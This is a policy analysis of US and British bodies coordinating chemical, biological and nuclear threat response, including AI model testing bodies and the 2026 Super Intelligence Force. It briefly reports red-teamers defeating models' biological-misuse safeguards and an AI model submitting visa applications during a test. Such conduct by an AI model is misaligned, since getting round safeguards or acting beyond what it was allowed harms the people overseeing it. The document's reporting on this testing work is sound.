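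### What the auditors found

The office was most successful at supplying equipment and training. Between 2019 and 2021 it bought more than 38,000 personal radiation detectors for federal agencies, and its programme to help cities detect nuclear material expanded from five regions to 13. It also helped pay for research into software that cut false alarms tenfold at one seaport. State and local officials in 15 jurisdictions told GAO they were generally satisfied with the equipment and training but wanted more regular contact.

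BioWatch, a biological programme the office inherited, was weaker. It uses about 600 air samplers, mostly outdoors, to look for signs of an attack in more than 30 areas. The government rushed it into service in 2003, and the National Academies later found that it had not been tested enough beforehand. The office's planned replacement ran into technical trouble because its sensors could not reliably distinguish pollen, soil and diesel exhaust from a biological agent.

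The office struggled more when it had to get other agencies to work together. In August 2018 GAO found that several parts of the department were separately buying chemical detectors and helping local authorities, with no overall direction. It recommended a joint strategy and a plan to carry it out. The strategy appeared in December 2019 and the plan in September 2021, three years after the recommendation. Reaching agreement may have caused some of the delay, since 16 parts of the department were involved in the plan.

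The office also stopped producing an assessment of gaps in the country's ability to detect nuclear and radiological material, which other agencies had valued. According to Defense Daily's *After Lapse, DHS Office Renewing Focus On Nuke Detection Architecture*, the office's acting head, Gary Rasicot, promised to revive and expand its work on these risks. Finding such gaps is one of the main jobs that supporters of a taskforce want done, but a dedicated office already had that job and let it lapse.

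A long dispute over new radiation monitors shows how little power the office had over its largest customer. The office was buying the monitors for Customs and Border Protection, which screens cargo at ports. An early analysis suggested that they could reduce false alarms by up to 99 percent. In tests, they produced more false alarms than the old monitors, and border officials estimated that each one would add 30 to 40 minutes of scanning a day. Installation was originally due between 2018 and 2020 but was delayed by several years.

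Border officials said the specifications required the monitors to detect threats they considered improbable, which made testing harder and false alarms more common. The weapons office disagreed and pointed out that the border agency had signed the specifications. Arnold and Mauroni's distinction between possible and plausible threats mattered in practice here, because somebody had to decide which threats justified stopping more trucks. The office dropped a planned second round of purchases after GAO told it to reconsider.

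By March 2024 the office had fully carried out nine of GAO's 13 earlier recommendations and part of another. GAO added five more that month. This is a respectable record for an office with such low morale, but it only shows how well the office was managed. GAO could not tell Congress whether the office had prevented an attack, although it could count detectors and check deadlines.

### The 2024 report on AI

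In his October 2023 order on AI, President Biden directed Homeland Security to examine how AI might affect CBRN threats. The department's weapons office consulted AI companies, model evaluators, think tanks and the Department of Energy. Its report reached the president about six months after the order, and the public version followed in June 2024. Having an existing office with contacts in these fields probably helped the department work that quickly.

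The report concentrated on chemical and biological weapons. Callahan, who led the office at the time, said in FedScoop's *DHS official* that much chemical and biological knowledge was openly available for AI models to learn from, whereas nuclear research was often on closed or classified networks. Although the office was responsible for all four kinds of weapon, it left nuclear threats to the department with the most expertise, the Department of Energy, which was preparing a separate, classified report on them.

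The report recommended guidance on keeping sensitive data out of the public material used to train models and on releasing AI tools for biological design, according to Defense One. It also recommended more oversight of access to remotely operated laboratories and a "safe harbour" to protect people from prosecution if they reported a danger. Callahan thought the safe harbour might need new regulation. No company or agency had to follow this advice. The office planned to pursue it through existing coordination groups and the White House.

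Callahan, who headed the closest thing the country had to a dedicated CBRN office, made part of the case for existing institutions. She said in Nover's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* that the department was not seeking new authorities "in the first instance" and pointed to laws on exports, technology transfer and intellectual property. She told FedScoop that spreading legal powers across the government could be an advantage because officials could attack a problem in several ways.

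The report's influence depended heavily on continued White House interest. Biden left office seven months after its publication, and Trump revoked the order that had commissioned it. The office closed less than two years later.

### How the office came apart

Congress was due to renew the Department of Homeland Security's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office in 2023. The House of Representatives agreed unanimously to renew it, Callahan writes in The Hill's *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*. Senator Rand Paul held up the renewal in the Senate, according to Talking Points Memo. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing the office and giving its work to other parts of the department.

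The department could not do this on its own because, since 2007, spending laws had barred it from using its general reorganisation power without Congress's explicit permission. In 2022 Congress made an exception so that some of the weapons office's functions could move elsewhere. The 2026 spending law allowed the department to dismantle the rest, as the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) explains. The legal restriction had delayed the break-up only until Congress no longer wanted to keep the office.

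Callahan opposed the closure, arguing that the office used less than 1 percent of the department's budget and supported networks that no single state could maintain. Officials in Seattle had told her that BioWatch committees were the only place where local leaders in health and public safety met regularly. She credits these relationships with helping the city respond quickly to COVID-19, although BioWatch was not designed to detect it. Her attachment to the office may color her account, but her example suggests that an audit of equipment can miss some benefits of coordination.

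On paper, most of the work continued. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026* lists transfers of about $375 million to seven parts of the department, with more than half going to FEMA. The office that had tried to connect these programmes no longer existed.

To limit the damage, Congress told the secretary to appoint a senior civil servant as coordinator and to explain within 90 days how the department would prevent any "degradation" of the office's former functions. Coyle wants Congress to go further by holding hearings and rewriting the underlying law, which still provides for an assistant secretary.

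The administration has since reconsidered the arrangement. Its 2027 budget proposal would create a separate weapons office inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs*. The same proposal would cut 867 positions from that agency. If Congress approved the proposal, staff who had just moved to FEMA or another agency might have to move again.

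### The White House health directorate

The global health security directorate is the closest precedent for a taskforce under the national security adviser. President Obama's National Security Council set it up in 2016, after governments and international bodies had responded slowly and confusedly to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It rested on a presidential decision rather than a law, and had a small staff and no programmes to fund. Its officials could call agencies together and draft policy for the president, but the departments carried it out.

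One of its products was a 69-page playbook for outbreaks and biological attacks. It listed the questions officials should ask at each stage and the agencies that should answer them. Such a document costs little and would be useful for AI-enabled weapons threats too. But a later White House could ignore the playbook, as the Trump administration largely did when COVID-19 arrived.

By then the directorate no longer existed as a separate unit. In May 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, merged it with the staff who worked on weapons proliferation. Its head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left the White House. In March 2020 Beth Cameron, who had run the original directorate, argued that its closure had contributed to the slow response to COVID-19. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged directorate, replied that the merger had removed duplication and kept the necessary expertise.

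The merged staff seems to have noticed the danger. The New York Times reported in April 2020 that the staff received intelligence in early January predicting that the virus would reach the United States. Within weeks they raised options such as keeping people home from work, but Trump did not recommend such measures until mid-March. If this account is right, the main failure came after the warning had reached the White House. A separate directorate might have argued more forcefully, but it could not have made the president agree.

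President Biden restored the directorate when he took office in January 2021. Earlier, Bill Clinton's White House had a health security adviser, the Bush administration closed that post in 2001, and officials brought back a similar one after the anthrax letters. Each time, the new staff had to rebuild contacts and knowledge that were lost when the previous staff left.

The separate pandemic office was established by law but still lost its staff in 2025. The law may at least have made the office easier to reopen.

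### The Ebola coordinator

On 30 September 2014, doctors in Dallas diagnosed the first case of Ebola in the United States. The patient died, and two nurses who had cared for him caught the disease. On 17 October President Obama named Ron Klain, a lawyer who had been chief of staff to two vice presidents, to coordinate the government's response. Klain reported to the national security adviser and the homeland security adviser. No law created his post, and he had no budget of his own.

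Klain could count on the president's attention and had a clear task, which was to keep the agencies' work moving and settle arguments between them. The health department prepared hospitals, the military built treatment centres in Liberia and the aid agency supported the wider effort in West Africa. In December Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency money, most of which went to the agencies doing the work.

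By early December the White House was reporting that 35 American hospitals could treat Ebola patients, up from three about two months earlier. The number of laboratories able to test for the virus had risen from 13 to 42 since August. Nobody caught Ebola in the United States after the two nurses did. Klain left in February 2015, as planned, and the post ended when he left.

Ron Klain, the White House Ebola coordinator, deserves only part of the credit for the response, because some of the preparations had started before he arrived and infections in Liberia were already falling. Critics complained that he had no medical training and was appointed two months after the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency. Still, the speed of the hospital preparations suggests that a coordinator can help when the president, Congress and the departments all want the same result.

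Unlike Klain, the Pentagon's organisation for countering roadside bombs had a large budget. The Pentagon created it in 2006 to protect troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, and it received about $18 billion over its first six years, which paid for research and equipment. Despite this spending, GAO reported in 2012 that the Pentagon still had no complete list of its own projects against such bombs, so it could not reliably spot duplication. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency absorbed the organisation in 2016.

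### How far the cases can be compared

The table compares the four main cases.

| Body | Legal basis | Money | Power over other agencies | Clearest result | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Counterterrorism Center | Executive order, then a 2004 law | Secret budget | Assigns roles in plans but cannot direct operations | Shared database of suspects | Has lasted over 20 years, but its parent office shrank in 2026 |
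| Homeland security weapons office | Departmental reorganisation, then a 2018 law | $402 million in 2021 | Wrote strategy and bought equipment | Detectors and training for federal and local partners | Congress let the department break it up in 2026 |
| Global health security directorate | Presidential decision | Staff costs only | Called meetings and drafted policy | Outbreak playbook, later largely ignored | Merged in 2018, revived in 2021, lost in 2025 |
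| Ebola coordinator | Presidential decision | None of its own; agencies received emergency funds | Relied on the president's backing | Many more hospitals ready for patients | Ended after about four months |

All four bodies are American and well known, and each left a public record because something went wrong or politicians argued about it. A department that coordinated others without controversy for 20 years would be less likely to attract a commission or an audit. Comparing only these four may therefore make new bodies look more important, and existing ones less capable, than they are.

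A coordinating body's effect is harder to judge when attacks are rare. In a hypothetical example, a country faces one serious CBRN attack every 20 years on average, and a new taskforce halves the risk. The chance of a decade without an attack rises from about 61 percent to 78 percent. Because such a decade is the most likely outcome either way, it would be very weak evidence that the taskforce had worked. An attack in the taskforce's first year would also not prove that it had failed.

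Auditors judge coordinating bodies by what they can count, such as plans, exercises and equipment. These measures can reveal a badly run body, but they may also encourage a body to buy detectors when its more important job is to settle a dispute between agencies. A taskforce could add tests, such as sending a realistic but fictitious warning through the system and recording how long it takes to reach someone who can act.

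Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Klain may have succeeded because he had strong political support, but he might have lost that support if American hospitals had seen more cases. Low morale may have weakened the weapons office, or its staff may have been unhappy because they could see that it was weak.

### What went with success

Having a clear task is the factor most closely linked with success. Klain could count hospitals and patients, and the counterterrorism centre's analysts could keep a single list of suspects. The weapons office, by contrast, had to cover four kinds of weapon, buy equipment, advise cities and write strategy. By this standard, matching AI companies' reports of suspicious users with secret intelligence is a manageable task for a small body. "Reducing AI-enabled weapons threats" is too broad, because nobody could tell whether the body was doing it well.

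Control of money mattered less than might be expected. The nuclear detection office and the Pentagon's roadside-bomb organisation both had the money for large programmes, but their coordination did not keep pace with their spending. Klain controlled no money but worked while Congress was funding the departments. A weapons taskforce would probably gain more from a say in departments' CBRN budgets than from a large equipment fund.

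A law helps a coordinating body last but does not guarantee that it stays fully staffed. The counterterrorism centre has survived several changes of president, whereas the health directorate lasted about two years before its first merger. But Gabbard cut back the counterproliferation centre despite the law behind it, and the weapons office was left with an uncertain legal future because Congress had made its authority temporary. Klain did not need a law because his task was over within months. A weapons taskforce's work would continue as companies released new AI models, so relying only on a president's decision would leave it more vulnerable than he was.

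Political support is the hardest condition to secure through institutional design. It was strongest after visible disasters and faded when the danger seemed to recede, so a taskforce that prevented attacks might struggle to keep it. One remedy is to have the taskforce run a service that other agencies rely on, such as the counterterrorism centre's database. An existing lead agency could run such a service too.

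The cases also suggest that the link to the national security adviser would be most useful in a crisis. Klain worked in the White House during one and could take a dispute to the president's closest advisers. The weapons office and the border agency had the same boss, the secretary of homeland security, yet their disagreement over monitors lasted for years. In an ordinary year, the national security adviser might have no more time for a dispute about false alarms than the secretary did.

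## The central AI security bodies set up since 2023

The United States created the National Counterterrorism Center and Homeland Security's weapons office to deal with dangers older than AI. Since 2023, Britain and the United States have set up central bodies for AI. Britain has the better-funded testing institute. The United States has a network of government testers and, since October 2026, a task force that reports to the president. If one of these bodies can take charge of AI-enabled weapons threats, another may be unnecessary.

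### How Britain's taskforce became an institute

In spring 2023, Rishi Sunak's government gave an initial £100 million to a new taskforce on advanced AI, modelled on the one that had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. It soon became known as the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Hogarth said the technology department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived.

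Hogarth's advisory board included both security officials, such as the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser, and AI researchers, such as Yoshua Bengio. The taskforce also worked with Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy of the former weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande, to examine whether chatbots could quickly teach people skills in the life sciences.

The taskforce was close to the dedicated-mission design, with a named leader, a small expert staff and access to the head of government. But it dealt with the risks of advanced AI in general. Although it could study how a model might help someone make a weapon, it had no authority to assign work to the police or the health department based on its findings.

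Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Labour kept the institute after defeating Sunak's Conservatives in the 2024 election. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and directed its work towards risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

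### Britain's tests of chemical and biological misuse

The institute published its first results on chemistry and biology in May 2024. It had asked leading models more than 600 private questions, and some models answered about as well as people with doctoral training. By December 2025 it had also studied how much models help people. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, though they did not have to carry out the plan.

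The institute also tests safeguards. Its specialists needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later. They eventually defeated the safeguards on every system they tested. In 2025 the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its biological safeguards, and the company fixed some of those weaknesses. A testing body can evidently make models safer without legal powers if the developer cooperates.

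Links with security agencies make these tests more realistic. When Kyle renamed the institute, he announced that it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which runs the Porton Down site, and with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. The institute has had access to weapons scientists and intelligence officers for longer than most foreign counterparts.

### Influence without legal power

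The institute is not a regulator, so it cannot make a developer hand over a model, delay a release or pay a fine. At Bletchley Park, leading companies agreed that governments should test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that several had not yet given the institute pre-release access. Cooperation improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, including on biology. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but Labour has yet to pass them into law.

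The institute does not run the response to a weapons threat either. The Home Office leads on terrorism, and the Cabinet Office coordinates the national strategy on biological security. If testers found that a new model could help someone make a chemical weapon, they would tell the company and these departments. Someone else would have to decide whether to warn chemical suppliers or brief hospitals.

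A new Cabinet committee on AI could make some of those decisions. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Andy Burnham would chair it. Cabinet committee decisions bind all ministers, so this one could settle a dispute between the Home Office and the technology department, which neither the institute nor the old taskforce could do. But the announcement was mainly about keeping humans in control of AI, and a committee covering all of AI will probably spend much of its time on other subjects. Prime ministers can also easily abolish such committees.

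### How Biden divided up weapons testing

The United States initially relied on existing agencies. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, divided the testing of AI models among agencies by type of weapon. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute would lead unclassified tests of whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons. The Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, would test for nuclear and radiological risks.

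Classified tests of AI models for chemical and biological weapons risks were harder to assign because no agency led the field. Biden gave the Energy and Homeland Security departments and the AI Safety Institute 210 days to agree on a plan. They had to consider how to keep other countries from mistaking the tests for weapons development. Energy would then provide facilities for a pilot project, while Homeland Security would supply information about threats and help interpret the results. That last job would have suited Homeland Security's weapons office, which has since closed.

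The Department of Energy had to finish a first nuclear and radiological evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. The AI Safety Institute had 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the developers agreed. All agencies had to send the institute their own test results within 30 days, and the institute would pass any serious finding to the developer.

Under this system, Commerce and Energy each had to report to the president through the national security adviser at least once a year. Energy also had to recommend whether any problems needed fixing. The adviser would also receive the plan for classified chemical and biological tests. These arrangements are the clearest American precedent for linking AI weapons testing to the adviser's office.

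The arrangement still fell short of a taskforce. Reports on different weapons were separate, and the adviser's staff would have had to combine them. Homeland Security could advise other agencies on reducing a risk, but the public part of the memorandum made no official responsible for checking that they did. A classified annex covered hostile uses of AI and may have gone further.

Biden also had little time left to carry out the memorandum. He signed it on 24 October 2024, and the earliest deadline for the new testing work was 120 days later, a month after he left office. The first annual reports were due in July 2025. The division of work therefore depended almost entirely on the next administration.

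### What became of the American testing taskforce

In November 2024, the AI Safety Institute set up a testing group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which let agencies do much of this work together. Members contributed specialists and equipment, designed tests together and held joint exercises in which they tried to get a model to behave dangerously. The Energy Department brought in ten of its national laboratories, which gave TRAINS good access to weapons experts.

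The U.S. Department of Commerce did not list the FBI, the CIA or ODNI among the founding members of TRAINS. Its main link to secret intelligence was the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. TRAINS was therefore better suited to testing what a model could do than to identifying the people who might misuse it.

When the Trump administration turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, CAISI kept the TRAINS taskforce, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, which helps testers measure the full danger. New agreements with companies also allowed classified tests, with TRAINS members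 as evaluators.

The Energy Department also continued its nuclear work. In August 2025, Anthropic and the department's nuclear security agency described a filter they had built together to separate worrying questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones. It was right about 96 percent of the time in early tests. The collaboration is a good example for people who think existing institutions are enough, because the agency with the secret knowledge worked directly with the company that had the model.

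*White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that the White House told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. Outsiders may now find it harder to judge the testing. There are good reasons to keep a report on biological weapons secret, but a total of 40 evaluations does not show how many covered CBRN weapons or whether anyone acted on the results.

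### Two presidential documents from June 2026

President Trump replaced Biden's approach with two documents he signed three days apart. The first, Executive Order 14409, ordered the voluntary process that officials had not finished building when the dispute over Mythos 5 began. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), limits the process to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their "advanced cyber capabilities".

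That definition could exclude a model that matters for weapons. A model trained mainly on biology might be excellent at designing organisms but mediocre at finding software flaws. It might never qualify, so its developer would have no reason to offer it for review under the order, though the developer could still take it to CAISI voluntarily. General-purpose models have tended to improve at biology and hacking together, so the most capable ones may well qualify. But government hackers would examine them for cyber risks, and the order does not require anyone to look for other risks.

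The order also rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the process could leave gaps if big developers decline to take part or the review period is too short to find the risks. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for the new work.

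Officials and leading companies met at the White House on 4 August and agreed on the details of a framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the framework private, which annoyed smaller AI companies.

The second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ended Biden's arrangement for weapons testing. It "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. It is mostly about helping the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI quickly. Its public text does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or replace the duties Biden had given to Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. The president did not address it to the secretary of commerce, whose department houses CAISI, or to the secretary of health.

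The White House's fact sheet on the change, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls NSM-25 outdated and blames it for slowing the adoption of AI and making the military depend on single suppliers. It does not object to the weapons tests. They may have lost their written basis as a side effect of a decision about something else, and the agencies can continue testing under their general powers. However, a presidential order no longer stands in the way of a department that wants to move its weapons scientists to other work.

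The memorandum also required a classified annex by early September, and that annex might deal with weapons. But the memorandum's public definition of "AI incident response" suggests a different focus, since it covers AI systems that malfunction, lose data or come under attack. Like Australia's definition of a cyber incident, it leaves out cases where a chatbot gives dangerous advice while working normally.

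Hersman sees this memorandum as a possible starting point for her fusion centre. The most useful part for this directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which can include sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff and testing models together. But the stated purpose is to protect American AI from theft and attack, so officials would have to stretch it to cover a customer's questions about a pathogen. The memorandum also calls for a reserve of outside AI experts to help the government when needed. This could ease the staff shortage if the reserve includes people who know about weapons.

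### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the most senior of the new bodies. He chose the name because he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will coordinate federal work on AI and report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

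The chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Together they could remove several obstacles to dealing with weapons threats. Clayton can get intelligence about hostile groups. Ferguson's commission enforces competition law, so it could tell companies when sharing information would not count as collusion. Kupor could make it easier to hire AI specialists.

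None of the four runs the health, energy or homeland security department, where much of the government's CBRN expertise is. Clayton's job on the task force is also very broad. He now leads discussions on domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The task force's reporting line to Wiles is at least as direct as the one supporters of a weapons task force want. She can quickly take a dispute to the president, and unlike Marco Rubio she does not also run the State Department. But the National Security Council's staff, who work for Rubio, normally coordinate weapons policy, and the task force will have to bring them in when a question involves a hostile state or a suspected plot.

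The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. It must work out how the government should handle AI within 120 days of that meeting, by 12 February 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the members also commissioned a study of AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel drawn largely from outside government. Its three parts will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use applications", meaning technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses; and the control of models and accountability for them.

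The study could get the weapons risk considered near the top of government. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons might fit under dual-use applications, though only biology appears in the title. The council can only advise, so its findings will matter if the task force turns them into work for particular departments. Its outside members may also need help from the intelligence agencies, since information about who is seeking a weapon is mostly secret.

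### Its work up to December

The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test, and did not involve weapons. The four leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that no new laws or rules were discussed at the October meeting, so it was unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

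Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (techniques for defeating a model's safeguards). It could become the established channel that companies lacked in the summer. It would clearly cover a jailbreak that made a model give advice on nerve agents, but it might not cover a suspicious customer whom the model refused to help.

The choice of Michael may also discourage some companies from reporting failures. He is a senior official at the Pentagon, which designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Anthropic might hesitate to send the department details of its failures, although the June shutdown gives it good reason to report them.

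On 12 November the task force considered how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to disclose cyberattacks without fear of legal trouble, according to the Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story. Michael described progress on national standards for reporting AI safety incidents. A 2015 law, due to expire in December, already gave companies some legal protection for sharing information about digital threats.

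Much of the remaining work concerns the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September. Amazon, whose complaint led to the June shutdown, is not a signatory. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes promises on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on it.

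Task force officials met the six companies on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They agreed on dates for four of the main goals of what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls a "nonbinding accord". The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the deadlines for minimum control standards and board reviews fall in January.

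One of the promises may bear directly on weapons. The Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, in *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), reported that the companies would publish a plan by the end of the year for technical safety controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. If they do, an auditor could check whether a company tests each new model for biological misuse and how quickly its staff review worrying conversations. The auditor would need specialists to judge the quality of the tests. Each audit would also cover only one company, so it would not reveal a customer who had moved from one company's chatbot to another's.

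### The new bodies compared with the taskforce design

The table compares the main bodies on the features that a weapons taskforce would need.

| Body | Responsibility for weapons | Access to intelligence | Power over departments | Permanence | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Tests for chemical and biological misuse | Works with defence and security agencies | None | In place since 2023, without a law of its own | More than 100 technical staff |
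| Cabinet committee on AI (Britain) | Part of a remit covering all of AI | Ministers can receive secret briefings | Its decisions bind ministers | Depends on the prime minister | Officials who support it |
| TRAINS (United States) | Tests for all four kinds of weapon | Mainly through the National Security Agency | None | In place since 2024, but its founding memorandum has gone | Specialists from more than ten agencies |
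| Super Intelligence Force (United States) | Commissioned a study that includes biosecurity | Led by the director of national intelligence | Coordinates them with the president's backing | 120 days for its first task | Four leaders who all have other jobs |

In both countries, the bodies with technical staff have little authority, and those with authority either have few specialists or cover many other subjects. Britain could connect the two by having the institute report directly to the Cabinet committee on weapons. The United States could do the same with TRAINS and the Super Intelligence Force. Neither step would need a new institution, but someone would have to manage the connection.

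These bodies are less secure than the permanence column suggests. TRAINS has lasted, but a president removed the memorandum behind it with one sentence. The Super Intelligence Force may well continue after February, and an extension would probably require only another presidential decision. If it closed, the reporting system could continue inside the Pentagon, but the companies would no longer have a link through it to the president's chief of staff.

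### Is a separate weapons mission still necessary?

These bodies seriously weaken the case for a dedicated mission. One model can help with both hacking and biology, and the same safety team at the company oversees both risks. A technique that defeats one set of safeguards may also defeat another. If the company had to report that technique to the Super Intelligence Force for its cyber effects and to a weapons taskforce for its biological ones, the two bodies might give conflicting instructions about the same model. A general AI body can assess the whole problem and refer the weapons part to specialists.

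Giving an existing body responsibility for weapons threats would also be quicker than setting up a new one. The Super Intelligence Force already has the president's attention, a chair with access to intelligence and direct contact with the companies. It created a working group for the accord within days and could create another for CBRN threats, using the scientists in TRAINS. In Britain, the AI Security Institute has spent three years building expertise, and a new taskforce would have to recruit experts from it.

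Supporters of a dedicated mission can reply that a body responsible for everything about AI will spend its time on the latest incidents. AI agents often cause cyber incidents, and each one produces victims, news stories and demands for action. A serious CBRN attack might not happen for decades. Officials could therefore neglect the weapons risk without deciding that it was unimportant. Hersman warned in July that arrangements designed for cyber threats would not work for the more sensitive dangers to come, and that cyber threats would not remain the main concern for long.

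The American record in 2026 mostly fits this prediction. Executive Order 14409 defines dangerous models by their cyber abilities, and the memorandum signed three days later removed the instructions on weapons testing. The November meeting was about cyberattacks. The commissioned study includes biosecurity, as reportedly do the companies' plans for technical controls, but as of early December the task force had not publicly assigned any agency a specific job on CBRN weapons.

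Two months is a short time to judge a new body, though, and some of its work on weapons may be secret. During those two months the government also issued its stricter policy on DNA screening, through the White House science office, so biosecurity was still on the agenda. Britain's institute is a better counterexample. It also has a broad remit, but it has kept a team on chemical and biological misuse and regularly published results. Having specialists whose only job is this work seems to protect it, and a general AI body can employ such people if its leaders choose to.

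The study due from the president's science advisers will give an early indication of what American leaders choose. A chapter that describes biological risks in general terms would add little to what Homeland Security reported in 2024. The chapter would be more useful if the task force used it to decide who tests models for each kind of weapon, who combines the results with intelligence and who answers to the president if nothing is done. Those duties could go to an existing agency, a small unit inside the Super Intelligence Force or a separate task force, but someone would have to keep doing them after 12 February.
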